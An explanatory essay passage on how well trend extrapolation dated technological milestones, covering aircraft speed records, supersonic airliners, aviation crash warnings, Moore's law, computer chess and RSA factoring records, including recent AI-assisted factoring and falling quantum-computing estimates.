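### When aircraft stopped getting faster

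Official airspeed records give a cleaner series, because they count only crewed aircraft that take off under their own power. From 1903 until just before 1956, the record rose by an average of 16 mph a year, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*. In 1956 a British research aircraft, the Fairey Delta 2, raised it by about 300 mph in one flight, equal to 19 years of progress at the old rate. From then until 1965 the record rose by 129 mph a year.

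The aircraft speed record was 2,070 mph in 1965 and 2,193 mph in 1976, and nobody has officially beaten it in the 50 years since. Adding 129 mph a year to the 1965 record gives 3,000 mph in 1972 and almost 3,500 mph in 1976. Doubling every decade from 30 mph in 1903 gives about 2,200 mph in 1965, close to the actual record, but 4,700 mph in 1976. *Slowdown* (Ammous, 2017) adds that scheduled flights now take longer than they used to.

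A forecaster using these trends would therefore have been badly wrong twice in a decade. In 1955, the long-run trend predicted a record of about 980 mph for 1965, less than half the actual figure. In 1965, both the recent trend and the long-run exponential predicted speeds that were far too high.

People who had seen forecasts of aircraft speed prove too cautious were poorly prepared for the rise to end. *Conservatives* quotes the engineer F. H. Clauser, who wrote in 1967 that old forecasts of aircraft speed had been too cautious. He said engineers always imagine a natural barrier ahead that will flatten the curve. He was right about the past, but aircraft speeds had almost stopped increasing by the time he wrote.

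Invention & Technology's *The Closing of the Aviation Frontier* traces the end to decisions about three American projects, all designed for about Mach 3:

- The B-70 bomber lost its production funding in 1959. Missiles could do its job, and in 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a spy plane flying at 70,000 feet, the altitude planned for the B-70.
- The F-12B interceptor flew well as a prototype, but the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, judged that slower and cheaper aircraft could deal with Soviet bombers. He refused to spend the money Congress had voted for it.
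- Congress stopped funding the Boeing supersonic airliner in 1971.

Physics made each increase in speed expensive. At Mach 3.2, friction and compression heat an aircraft to more than 600 °F, too hot for aluminium, so Lockheed built its SR-71 spy plane from titanium. Drill bits wore out after 17 holes, and panels welded in summer fell apart because of chlorine in the tap water used to wash them. Lockheed solved these problems, and the SR-71 holds the 1976 speed record. The Air Force could have had more aircraft like it, but the government didn't think the speed was worth the price. Processor makers made a similar choice about clock speed 40 years later.

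### Cockburn's warning

At least one expert saw that the causes of growth in aircraft speed had changed. Cockburn (1968), in *A New Phase in Aviation?*, noted that the speeds of military and civil aircraft had doubled every decade for more than 50 years, but he argued that forecasters needed a new basis for prediction. He wrote that innovation depended increasingly on cost, and he doubted that the quest for speed was still the main incentive.

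He correctly predicted that subsonic aircraft would remain the mainstay of aviation for many years and that nobody would soon want hypersonic ones, which fly at Mach 5 or more. But he expected supersonic airliners to meet a growing demand on long routes. This may be partly because he estimated that transport efficiency stayed roughly constant above high subsonic speeds, with peaks near Mach 0.8 and Mach 3. In practice, supersonic flight used five to seven times as much fuel as subsonic flight.

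Cockburn did what critics of extrapolation usually recommend. He asked what had caused the trend and found that the causes had weakened. From this he could infer that the doubling might stop, but not where, and he set the limit for airliners one step too high.

### Supersonic airliners

Many people in the industry assumed that supersonic airliners would come next. Romberg, an engineer at Boeing, wrote that past technical progress should guide any estimate of future air travel, and that supersonic aircraft would probably carry most long-haul traffic. The forecasts below are for sales over different periods.

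| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| British government committee, 1959 | 150 to 500 supersonic airliners |
| International Air Transport Association, 1967 | 1,250 of all types between 1972 and 1978 |
| British Aircraft Corporation, Concorde's British manufacturer | At least 250 Concordes |
| William Magruder, manager of the US programme | 500 of the Boeing design |
| **Entered airline service** | **14 Concordes, no Boeings, a few Soviet Tu-144s** |

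The 1967 forecast and the Concorde figures come from Flight International. The forecast was too high by a factor of about 90, even counting every sale after 1978. Magruder's number was more a sales argument than a forecast. He was defending $1.3 billion of public money, and told critics that the government would recover it by the 300th sale and make a billion dollars "when we sell 500 airplanes".

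Many Boeing staff also expected supersonic aircraft to take passengers from the company's new 747, so Boeing put the cockpit above the main deck to make the plane easier to convert for freight. By the late 1990s, Boeing had built about 1,200 of its 747s.

The speed trend predicted the first supersonic passenger service fairly well. IPCC's *Aircraft Historical and Future Developments* puts the cruising speed of airliners at about 450 knots at the end of the 1950s. Doubling every decade from there gives Concorde's cruising speed, about 1,150 knots, in 1973, and Concorde entered service in 1976. The same trend reaches 2,700 knots in 1986, and in the late 1960s the British designer Barnes Wallis predicted a 2,700-knot airliner by the 1980s. But most airliners today cruise at about 500 knots. The trend was much better at predicting when engineers could build a supersonic airliner than when airlines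 would want a fleet of them.

Fuel was the largest obstacle. A supersonic aircraft creates shock waves, which carry away energy and add drag. Concorde needed so much fuel to cross the Atlantic that passengers and cargo made up only about 6% of its weight, compared with 20% for a 747. It cost twice as much to operate as a 747 and carried about a quarter of the passengers. The oil crisis of the early 1970s raised the price of fuel, and airlines stopped making speed their top priority.

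Noise ruled out many of the best routes. Shock waves from a supersonic aircraft reach the ground as a sonic boom. When the US government tested booms over Oklahoma City in 1964, 27% of residents said they could not accept them regularly. The head of American Airlines said that a midnight flight from New York to California would wake ten million people. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, which left mainly ocean crossings. Engine noise around airports was also a problem, and it became harder to solve as the rules for new aircraft tightened.

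Demand was therefore much smaller than the forecasts assumed. Airlines once held options on more than 100 Concordes, but nearly all the airlines withdrew. The state airlines of Britain and France were the only buyers, and they paid far less than the planes cost to build. Only the route between London and New York made money, and Concorde last flew in 2003.

In late 2026, no airline flies passengers faster than sound, but several companies are trying to bring supersonic travel back. Boom, the best known in the United States, flew a small supersonic demonstrator faster than sound in January 2025, but its planned airliner has yet to fly. In June 2025, an executive order directed American regulators to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land. That October, NASA first flew the X-59, which it designed to soften the sonic boom to a thump. These steps address noise but do little to change fuel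 costs.

### Dating fighter aircraft

Eight years after the last speed record, *Forecasting maximum speed of aeroplanes* (Murthy and Staib, 1984) compared eight models for forecasting aircraft speed from past trends. *Predicting U.S. Jet Fighter Aircraft Introductions from 1944 to 1982* (Inman, Anderson and Harmon, 2006) is a more useful test of whether trends can predict dates, because it fitted its models without the later data. It used the 19 American jet fighters that first flew before 1960 to predict when seven later ones would first fly.

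They described each aircraft by its top speed, payload, missile range and average flying time between failures. One method was regression, which finds the weighted sum of these four numbers that best matches the years of the early aircraft. The other builds a frontier from the best combinations of the four achieved so far, and measures how fast new aircraft push it outwards. To date a later fighter, it asks how far that fighter lies beyond the frontier of 1959:

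$$t = t_{\text{eff}} + \frac{\ln(1/\varphi)}{\ln \gamma}.$$

Here $\varphi$ is the fraction of the new fighter's performance that the older aircraft achieved, $\gamma$ is the yearly growth factor of the frontier, and $t_{\text{eff}}$ is the average date of the older aircraft in the comparison. This is the doubling formula with a different starting date. Their results imply growth of about 6.9% a year, or a doubling roughly every ten years, which happens to match Cockburn's figure for speed. For the F-15, $\varphi$ is 0.30 and the starting date is 1956. The remaining 1.7 doublings take 18 years, so the formula gives 1974, two years after the F-15 first flew in 1972.

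| Fighter | First flight | Error of frontier method (years) | Error of regression (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-4E | 1967 | −3.0 | −7.8 |
| F-14 | 1971 | +6.0 | −8.4 |
| F-5E | 1971 | +7.0 | +5.3 |
| F-15 | 1972 | +2.0 | −4.4 |
| F-16 | 1974 | −2.2 | −6.2 |
| F-18 | 1978 | −1.6 | −6.3 |
| F-20 | 1982 | −4.2 | −6.9 |
| Average size of error | | 3.7 | 6.4 |

A minus sign means the forecast was too early. The regression fitted the aircraft from before 1960 very well, with a typical error of about three years, but its error doubled on aircraft that were not used to fit it. Six of its seven forecasts were too early, as one would expect if progress slowed after 1960.

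The frontier method had no lower an average error than a very simple guess. Inman and colleagues imagined an analyst in 1960 who knows that seven fighters will appear over the next 22 years. If the analyst had ignored the specifications and guessed 1971, the middle of the period, for all seven, the average error would also have been 3.7 years. The method also got the order wrong, placing the F-5E last although it was among the first three to fly.

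The F-5E shows one way such a method goes wrong. Its designers got good figures on the four measures by sacrificing range, which was the shortest of any aircraft in the study. Range was not one of the four, so the model counted the trade-off as progress and dated the aircraft seven years too late.

Inman and colleagues also gave the analyst an unrealistic advantage by supplying the specifications of aircraft that nobody had yet designed. The models only had to estimate when such aircraft would be possible, whereas a real forecaster in 1960 would also have had to guess what the Air Force would want. For fighters after 1982, one of the most important requirements was a small radar profile, which none of the four measures captures.

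## Does publishing a date change when the threshold is crossed?

Forecasts of supersonic travel changed the shape of the 747 but did not bring supersonic fleets any closer. Other forecasts do change when the predicted event happens, because readers can act on them. A self-fulfilling forecast leads people to make it come true. The usual example is a rumour that a sound bank will fail, which leads depositors to withdraw their money and ruins the bank. A self-defeating forecast leads people to prevent what it predicts.

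Checking whether the date came true is a poor way to score a forecast that people reacted to. Suppose a trend would reach its threshold in year $t_0$ if nobody published anything. A forecaster announces the year $d$, people react, and the trend reaches the threshold in year $t_d$. The gap between $d$ and $t_0$ measures how well the forecaster read the trend, but we can only observe $t_d$. For example, if chipmakers would have reached a node in 2013 but hurry and reach it in 2010 because that date was published, a forecast that was three years off gets a perfect score. Similarly, a warning that was exactly right looks completely wrong if people respond by preventing the event.

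Many warnings come with a condition, such as "if the accident rate stays the same". A fairer test is whether the condition held and whether the rest of the calculation was right.

### Did Moore's law hold because people believed it?

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued in the 1990s that technical trends persist partly because engineers and managers expect them to and invest accordingly. Harro van Lente and Arie Rip described in 1998 how such a shared expectation turns into a requirement. For example, if a chipmaker's rivals are going to double the number of components on a chip every two years, planning for less will leave it with obsolete products, while planning for more will require tools its suppliers haven't finished.

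According to Spencer and Seidel, many organisations used the 1992 roadmap to draw up development plans and rank their investments. The roadmap also concluded that spending was out of balance between factory technology and areas such as design, testing and packaging, and in 1993 SEMATECH's board ordered new work in those areas.

That doesn't settle how much the pace depended on belief. The number of components on a chip had been doubling steadily for three decades before the first industry-wide roadmap. Publishing a date also sometimes made it wrong, because companies tried to beat it. This may partly explain why 130 nm arrived two years ahead of the date published in 1994.

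Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb measured the effort behind the doubling in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They added up research spending by chipmakers and their equipment suppliers, and divided it by the wage of highly skilled workers. The result is the number of researchers the money could have hired. They then calculated

$$\text{research productivity} = \frac{\text{yearly growth in transistors per chip}}{\text{number of researchers}}.$$

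Growth stayed near 35% a year from the early 1970s to 2014, but the number of researchers rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or about 7% a year. At the productivity of 2014, the research workforce of the early 1970s would have managed growth of only about 2% a year. (This exaggerates what the industry would have lost with fewer researchers, since they would also have reached the hard problems later.)

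So companies had to spend more on each successive doubling. That fits the self-fulfilling account, but it could also be explained by better chips opening larger markets, which gave chipmakers a reason to spend more. Either way, the rising spending shows that coordination could keep the trend going only while effort could grow. Effort could grow for a long time because chip sales rose by more than 15% a year for several decades, by Spencer and Seidel's figures. Publishing a target made little difference where physics limited progress, as it did with clock speed.

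### A crash almost every week

In the 1990s, people in aviation began warning that growing traffic would lead to frequent crashes. The White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security's *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997) attributes the best-known version to Boeing, which warned that unless the global accident rate fell, an airliner would crash somewhere in the world "almost weekly" by 2015.

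Time's *Our Regularly Scheduled Crash* describes a Boeing analysis that projected fatal crashes that destroy the aircraft would rise from about 13 a year in the 1980s to between 20 and 25 a year by 2005. Weener (1992), in *Action Must Be Taken to Further Reduce the Current Accident Rate*, projected five more accidents a year by 2005 even if the accident rate kept falling gradually. Weener, a chief engineer at Boeing, wrote that nobody should accept the increase as inevitable and listed measures to prevent it.

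The clearest account of the arithmetic comes from the National Civil Aviation Review Commission, a body set up by Congress. Its safety report, reprinted in Flight Safety Foundation's *A Safe Flight into the Next Millennium* (1998), combines one rising trend with one flat one. Airlines worldwide made 16.3 million jet flights in 1997, and the commission expected more than 25 million by 2010. The rate of hull losses, accidents that leave an aircraft beyond repair, had stayed between one and three per million flights for 30 years. If it stayed there, the commission expected a large-jet accident every seven to ten days by 2010. The longer interval corresponds to Weener's figure of about 1.5 hull losses per million flights:

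$$25 \text{ million flights} \times 1.5 \text{ per million} = 37.5 \text{ a year}.$$

The commission's traffic forecast was only a little low. For 2010, Claims Journal (2011) gives airline industry figures of 17 accidents to Western-built jets and 0.61 hull losses per million flights, which implies about 28 million flights. But the loss rate was less than half of 1.5 per million, so the accidents came about three weeks apart.

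AeroSafety World's *On-Board Fatalities Plummet* (2016) counts 28 accidents of all kinds involving Western-built jets in 2015, the year of Boeing's forecast. Six destroyed the aircraft, and none killed anyone on board. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2016) lists at least ten hull losses because it also counts damaged aircraft that were never repaired. Boeing excludes deliberate acts, which killed everyone aboard a Germanwings flight and a Russian airliner over Egypt in 2015. The review commission's accident rates also excluded sabotage.

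Traffic has kept growing since. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) counts 33.1 million departures and six hull losses in 2025. Air India Flight 171 would make it seven, but Boeing left it out because the cause was still undetermined. At 1.5 hull losses per million departures, there would have been about 50, or almost one a week. The prediction failed because the rate fell, but the warning was right about what would happen if the rate stayed flat, although its date was somewhat too early.

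### How much did the warning cause?

The White House commission recommended cutting the US fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which brought together regulators, manufacturers, airlines and unions, took on the work for airlines. According to AeroSafety World (2007), for each major type of accident, one group of specialists reconstructed past crashes step by step and listed what could have prevented them. They found 106 possible measures against flying a working aircraft into the ground and 292 against losing control in flight. A second group kept the measures that were effective, affordable and quick enough to introduce.

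Ten years later, the size of the improvement depended on how people measured it.

| Measure for US airlines | Fall |
|---|---|
| Fatal accidents per departure, in the three years to September 2007 compared with the three years to September 1997 | 65% |
| Risk of fatal accidents by late 2007, estimated by the safety team | 73% |
| Fatality risk, 1998 to 2008 | 83% |

The first figure, from Purser (2007), is the closest to a plain count, but the rounded rates given with it imply a fall of only 56%. The second is an estimate of how much of the risk in past accidents the team's measures would remove. The third comes from a page by the FAA, the US aviation regulator. *Out Front on Airline Safety* credits new aircraft and regulations as well as the safety team.

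The forecast seems to have been one cause of the safety efforts of the 1990s. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2000), a study by Congress's audit office, attributes those efforts to a series of fatal crashes and to concern that more traffic would mean more crashes. The White House commission likewise gave the expected growth in traffic as its reason for concentrating on the accident rate. If traffic had been expected to stay flat along with the accident rate, there would have been less reason to demand such a large cut.

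The timing suggests that the crashes mattered more than the forecast. In March 1991, the Los Angeles Times' *Are We Destined to Die in the Air?* was already warning of a major accident every two or three weeks by 2005. Some response followed in 1993, when an international task force set out to halve crashes into terrain by 1998, and in 1995, when a conference produced 173 safety initiatives. But according to GAO, the fatal accident rate hardly changed, and officials blamed a lack of coordination. The joint programme began only after 13 major fatal accidents on US airlines killed 841 people in 30 months.

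Some of the fall would probably have happened anyway. US passenger airlines averaged two fatal crashes into terrain a year until the mid-1970s, according to FAA safety material. In 1975 the FAA ordered airlines to install devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground, and Weener's figures show such crashes dropping to zero for several years. Better versions were entering service by the late 1990s. Worldwide, Flight Safety Foundation's *Leveling off* puts the rate of major jet accidents at 0.54 per million departures in 2010, barely below the previous decade's average of 0.57. That measure is narrower than hull losses, so it isn't exactly comparable with the older figures. Still, the small difference suggests that much of the global improvement came before the American team had finished most of its projects.

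Luck may also have helped, since the target was measured from a period that included a bad run of crashes. The White House commission gave the US rate as 0.3 fatal accidents per million departures. Purser's figure for 2007, one per 4.5 million, is 0.22 per million, only about a quarter lower. But the two figures may not cover the same flights, and GAO's counts are evidence against this explanation. Including small commuter airlines, GAO found six fatal accidents a year in 1994–96, compared with an average of 8.5 a year over 1988–97.

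The forecast therefore probably contributed modestly to the fall. It helped set the target, and people worked towards it because of the crashes. Nobody can put a percentage on the forecast's share because, as GAO noted, fatal accidents are too rare to show whether any single safety measure works.

### Carbon budgets since 2015

A carbon budget's run-out date is the same kind of warning, and the scientists who publish it would be glad if it proved wrong.

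Governments have done a little to prove the forecast wrong since they adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015. If CO2 emissions had kept growing at the previous decade's rate of 1.7% a year, they would have reached about 48 billion tonnes in 2025, but they were about 42 billion. Over the ten years, the difference adds up to roughly 33 billion tonnes, which is less than ten months of emissions, or about 0.015 °C of warming.

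The effect is smaller still when measured against what the 1.5 °C limit requires. In the IPCC's 2018 scenarios that keep warming close to 1.5 °C, CO2 emissions fall by about 45% between 2010 and 2030, but in 2025 they were still above their 2010 level. The published budgets can't explain the whole slowdown either. Emissions from fossil fuels almost stopped growing in 2014 and 2015, partly because China's coal use had levelled off, and solar and wind power later became much cheaper.

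The run-out dates can be scored almost like ordinary forecasts because people have reacted so little to them. The dates have moved mainly because scientists revised their estimates, as an earlier section showed.

### Who could act, and who paid

Most of the people who published the chip roadmaps would also build the chips. Similarly, each organisation in the aviation safety team sent senior officials who could commit it to specific actions, so the organisations usually did what the team agreed. No comparable group controls the world's emissions, which depend on nearly 200 governments and on billions of people who buy fuel and electricity.

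Airlines also stood to gain from what they paid for. The safety team estimated that its plan would cost government and industry $540 million over 13 years and save more than $670 million every year, by cutting the average cost of accidents from $90 to $32 per flight. Even if the savings were a tenth as large, they would exceed the cost. Competing airlines also shared an interest in safety, because a crash by one frightens the passengers of all. Chipmakers competed fiercely over products, but they all needed their suppliers to be ready on time, and they could sell the improvements that came with each doubling. By contrast, a country that cuts emissions pays most of the cost itself, while the benefit is spread across the world and over many decades, so its government may prefer that other countries make the cuts even if every government agrees about the danger.

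Private flying is a useful comparison because it had the same regulator and the same kind of warning. GAO projected that growing traffic would raise fatal accidents in general aviation, which is mostly small private aircraft, from 380 a year to 484 by 2007. These aircraft accounted for 98% of fatal accidents in US aviation and 82% of the deaths. But they have a great many owners, and no committee could commit them all to buying new equipment. GAO also found particular doubt in this group that safety measures would be funded. The programme set a goal of 350 fatal accidents in 2007 for general aviation, rather than the 80% target, although there had already been only 354 in 1999. Its interim goal for the next three years was 379.

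## How well did trends date milestones in chess and code-breaking?

Forecasts of milestones in chess and code-breaking are simpler to score than warnings about air crashes, because publishing a date doesn't make a world chess champion easier to beat or a large number easier to factor. Both fields also had long records of measurements and a threshold that everyone could state in advance.

### How much strength a faster computer buys

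Chess players measure strength with the Elo rating, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results. A win counts as one point and a draw as half. A player rated $d$ points above an opponent expects to win this share of the points:

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}.$$

Chess players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 50%, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent has an expected score of 64%. Programs that play rated humans get ratings on the same scale.

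In the 1970s, chess programs on the fastest general-purpose computers could look about seven plies ahead, a ply being one move by one side. According to *a short history of computer chess*, each further ply needed about five times the speed, so Ken Thompson and a colleague at Bell Laboratories built Belle, a machine that could only play chess. It examined about 180,000 positions a second, compared with 5,000 on a supercomputer, and looked eight or nine plies ahead.

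*(Game-)tree searcher search* credits Thompson with realising that chess strength goes with computing power. In the late 1970s Thompson tested this by playing Belle against itself, with one side looking a ply further ahead. In 20-game matches, the three-ply version scored 4 points against the four-ply version, which scored 5.5 against the five-ply version. By the Elo formula, the deeper searcher was stronger by about 240 points in the first match and 170 in the second. A larger experiment tested every pairing from four to nine plies. Each extra ply added about 250 points at the lower depths, but less once the program's rating passed about 2,000.

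A fivefold increase in speed is 2.3 doublings, so 250 points per ply is a little over 100 points per doubling. If computer speed doubles every $T$ years and each doubling adds $g$ points, the wait is

$$\text{years to crossing} = T \cdot \frac{R_{\text{champion}} - R_{\text{program}}}{g}.$$

Belle's rating was about 2,250 around 1983, and the threshold turned out to be Garry Kasparov's rating of about 2,800. If computing power doubles every 18 months and each doubling adds 100 points, a program reaches 2,800 in about 1991. At only 50 points per doubling, it gets there in 1999 or 2000.

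IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second, ten doublings from Belle's speed, so chess machines had gained about 55 points per doubling. Some of that gain came from better software, so speed alone added less than that. The diminishing returns that Thompson saw above 2,000 therefore made a large difference to the date. Thompson's estimate based on search depth was more accurate. He later recalled roughly calculating in the early 1980s that a program would compete for the world title at 12 or 13 plies, and Deep Blue searched to about that depth.

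### Forecasts of a computer champion

Deep Thought began as a student project at Carnegie Mellon University. In 1988 it became the first machine to play chess at grandmaster level, and the next year it became an IBM project. Its designers, Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, described it in Scientific American in October 1990, with a graph that pointed to a rating of 3,200 by 1992.

In a 1996 interview, *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, Scientific American asked the team why this hadn't happened. Murray Campbell answered that many readers had misinterpreted the graph, which depended on present trends continuing and on other assumptions. C. J. Tan, the project's manager, said it had taken longer than expected.

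The ratings part of the forecast was fairly reasonable. The team planned a machine about 1,000 times as fast as Deep Thought, or ten doublings, and Deep Thought's international rating was around 2,550. Reaching 3,200 would therefore take 65 points per doubling, not far above the long-run figure of 55. The hardware schedule was the larger problem. Hsu's slides, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, show that design of the new chip was fully under way only from 1992, the year the team had hoped to have the machine. The first chip came out in 1995 and an improved one in 1997. For much of this time the team had about three members, and the machine that won in 1997 was about 270 times as fast as Deep Thought rather than the planned 1,000.

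Other predictions were also too early, though by less. Compute!'s *Deep Thought* (February 1990) quoted Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery predicting that a computer would be world champion within four years. Kasparov made the opposite mistake. When journalists asked him in January 1988 whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000, he said "No way", but the computer Deep Thought did so that same year.

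These errors are small beside those of the 1950s. In *DeepThought*, an essay from about 1989, Anonymous Rebel recalls that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected a computer to beat any human by 1967, while critics at the time held that a computer could never master chess. Simon was 30 years too early. Forecasters in the 1950s had no trend to extrapolate, because the few existing programs had no ratings and nobody had measured how much extra speed improved play. By 1990 forecasters had both ratings and measurements of the effect of speed, and their dates were three to five years early. But they were also much closer to the event, so part of the reduction in error would be expected anyway.

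Even the date of the crossing is slightly arbitrary, because six games are too few to show which player was stronger. Kasparov beat an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996 and lost the rematch by only 3½–2½.

### Brent's line for factoring records

RSA, one of the most widely used encryption methods, relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Each public key contains a very large number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can read the messages. Key sizes are measured in bits, or binary digits, so a 768-bit key contains a number of up to 232 decimal digits. In 1991 the company RSA published a list of such numbers and offered cash prizes for factoring them.

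AI Impacts found that the factoring record rose by about six digits a year between 1988 and 2009, and that half of the new records came within two years of the one before. But adding six digits doesn't always take the same amount of work, so no theory supports fitting a straight line to the number of digits.

Brent (2000), in *Recent Progress and Prospects for Integer Factorisation Algorithms*, chose the scale from the mathematics of the problem. The best method for large numbers is the number field sieve. For a number $N$, its running time is roughly

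$$\exp\!\left(c\,(\ln N)^{1/3}(\ln\ln N)^{2/3}\right),$$

where $c$ is a constant. The logarithm of $N$ is proportional to its number of digits, $D$, and the factor with the double logarithm changes very slowly. The logarithm of the work therefore grows roughly as the cube root of $D$. If computing power grows exponentially, its logarithm grows by the same amount each year, and so should the cube root of $D$. Brent fitted a line to past records and got

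$$D^{1/3} = \frac{Y - 1928.6}{13.24}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad Y = 13.24\,D^{1/3} + 1928.6,$$

where $Y$ is the year. The cube root of 232 is 6.145, which puts the factoring of a 768-bit key at 2009.95, or December 2009. For a 1024-bit key, with 309 digits, the cube root is 6.761 and the date is early 2018.

| Number | Decimal digits | Date from Brent's line | Factored |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-200 | 200 | January 2006 | May 2005 |
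| RSA-768 | 232 | December 2009 | December 2009 |
| RSA-240 | 240 | November 2010 | December 2019 |
| RSA-250 | 250 | January 2012 | February 2020 |
| RSA-260 | 260 | February 2013 | September 2026 |
| RSA-896 | 270 | March 2014 | September 2026 |
| 1024-bit key | 309 | February 2018 | Not yet |

The dates up to 2020 come from *Integer Factoring Records*, a list kept by a French computing laboratory. A team led by Thorsten Kleinjung factored RSA-768 on 12 December 2009, the month predicted by a formula published nearly ten years earlier. Matching the exact month was luck, but the forecast was good.

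The next forecast from the same line failed. On 1 December 2026, according to *Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks the records, nobody had publicly factored a 1024-bit challenge number. The record was 896 bits, or 270 digits, when Brent's line would have reached about 407 digits. (An intelligence agency that had done better would probably not announce it.)

### Why the record slowed

Brent wrote that progress over the previous 30 years had come from both faster computers and new algorithms, and warned that extrapolating the recent figures was risky because further improvements were hard to foresee. By the running-time formula, the work doubles about 23 times between the 512-bit number that held the record in 1999 and a 1024-bit number. Brent's line fits those doublings into 18 years, or one every ten months. Moore's law, which Brent took as a doubling every 18 months, would supply only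 about half of them in that time, so the line depended on larger efforts and better methods for the rest.

Trends dated factoring records well until 2009, but the computing effort behind the records grew little over the next decade. Factoring RSA-768 took the equivalent of 2,000 years on a single processor core, according to Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored*. *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) gives about 2,700 core-years for the record ten years later, only 35% more. The running-time formula makes RSA-250 about six times harder than RSA-768, so most of the gain came from better cores and software.

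One likely reason is that there was less to gain from a record. The company RSA had closed its contest, saying that the industry now understood the strength of its algorithms well enough. Factoring a 1024-bit number would have taken about 200 times as much work as RSA-250, or about 540,000 core-years. A large company or a government could have paid for that around 2020, but a few academics borrowing idle machines could not. Brent's date may therefore have been a better estimate of when factoring a 1024-bit number would become feasible than of when someone would do it. Similarly, the speed trend had dated the first supersonic airliner but not a market for it.

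The effort picked up again in 2026, when Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260 on 3 September. Hall, in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, reports an expert's estimate that factoring RSA-260 should cost about three times as much as factoring RSA-250. According to kjfriedo's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, Lu used the known algorithm but moved the heavy calculations to graphics processors (GPUs), and AI agents helped write and tune the code. This cut the cost of the most expensive step to about a tenth. The computation took 4,900 GPU-days over about two weeks, and Lu valued it at $414,000.

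The RSA-260 record lasted 16 days (Ivezic 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, reports factoring the 896-bit number on 19 September with help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, using about 30 GPU-years of computing. A 1024-bit number would need about 30 times as much, or 900 GPU-years, which would cost very roughly $28 million at Lu's prices. Breaking a 2048-bit key, the common standard today, would be about 35 billion times harder than factoring RSA-896.

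A more cautious forecaster in 1999 could have allowed only for Moore's law, ignoring algorithms and growing budgets. Starting from that year's 512-bit record, 18 doublings at 18 months each lead to an 896-bit record in mid-2026, a few months before it happened. But the same method would have predicted that RSA-768 would be factored in 2018, eight years too late. Progress beyond Moore's law before 2009 happened to cancel out the stagnation afterwards, so neither line was a reliable guide for the whole period.

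### When the threshold comes down

Quantum computers store information in qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1. They could factor a 2048-bit number in far fewer steps than ordinary computers by using an algorithm that the mathematician Peter Shor found in 1994. Its running time grows only as a power of the number of digits. Existing qubits make too many errors to run it on large numbers, so engineers plan to combine many physical qubits into each reliable "logical" qubit. The threshold for breaking RSA is the number of physical qubits needed to factor a number of this size.

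Sevilla and Riedel (2020), in *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, combined the qubit counts and error rates of existing quantum computers into one measure, an equivalent number of logical qubits, and extended its exponential trend. They concluded with 95% confidence that 2048-bit keys would be safe from quantum computers until 2039. They considered their assumption of continued exponential progress generally optimistic, so 2039 was meant as an early limit rather than a best guess.

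Their forecast can't be scored yet, but the estimated threshold has fallen substantially since they made it. The table gives estimates for factoring one 2048-bit number.

| Published | Source | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Gidney and Ekerå | 20 million | 8 hours |
| May 2025 | Gidney | Under 1 million | About 5 days |
| February 2026 | *The Pinnacle Architecture* | 1 million | 8 hours |
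| February 2026 | *The Pinnacle Architecture* | Under 100,000 | About a month |
| October 2026 | *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* | 611,000 | 1.25 hours |
| October 2026 | *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* | 22,593 | 3.14 days |

The baseline design, from *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019), already required about 100 times less than comparable earlier designs, counting both qubits and time. It needs about 6,200 logical qubits. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) cut this to about 1,400, a factor of more than four, with a better algorithm. Most of the remaining reduction in physical qubits comes from packing the logical qubits more densely.

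But much of that 20-fold reduction came from letting the computation run for five days instead of eight hours, so the number of qubits multiplied by the time fell by only about a quarter. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) improves more on this measure. It keeps Gidney's algorithm but uses a more efficient error-correcting code, and matches the eight hours of 2019 with a twentieth of the qubits. However, it needs connections between distant qubits, which are harder to build than links between neighbours.

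The latest estimates also assume different machines. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) uses individual atoms as qubits. It says codes like Pinnacle's could reduce the number of qubits needed to below 100,000, but expects them to make the computation much slower, and recommends building several hundred thousand. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) uses superconducting qubits designed to make one of the two main types of error very rare. It estimates 22,593 qubits, or about 45,000 in a less favourable case. Nobody has built either kind of machine at anything like this scale, so the design with the lowest number in the table may not be the first built.

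A falling threshold changes the formula for the crossing date. Suppose the quantity $x_0$ doubles every $T$ years, while the threshold $L_0$ halves every $H$ years. The gap then closes from both sides:

$$\text{years to crossing} = \frac{\log_2(L_0/x_0)}{1/T + 1/H}.$$

If the threshold halves as fast as the quantity doubles, the wait is half as long as for a fixed threshold. The threshold's fall from 20 million qubits to 100,000 is 7.6 halvings. If the number of qubits doubled every two years and their quality stayed the same, that fall alone would make the date 15 years earlier.

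Extrapolating the fall in the number of qubits required would be risky. Hardware usually improves in many small steps, but the requirement drops when somebody has an idea, and there must be some minimum below which no design works. Before Shor's discovery, nobody knew of any number of qubits that would be enough. New ideas can help ordinary computers too. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 AI agents at Google DeepMind found a cheaper way to factor 1024-bit keys, though larger keys remain secure.

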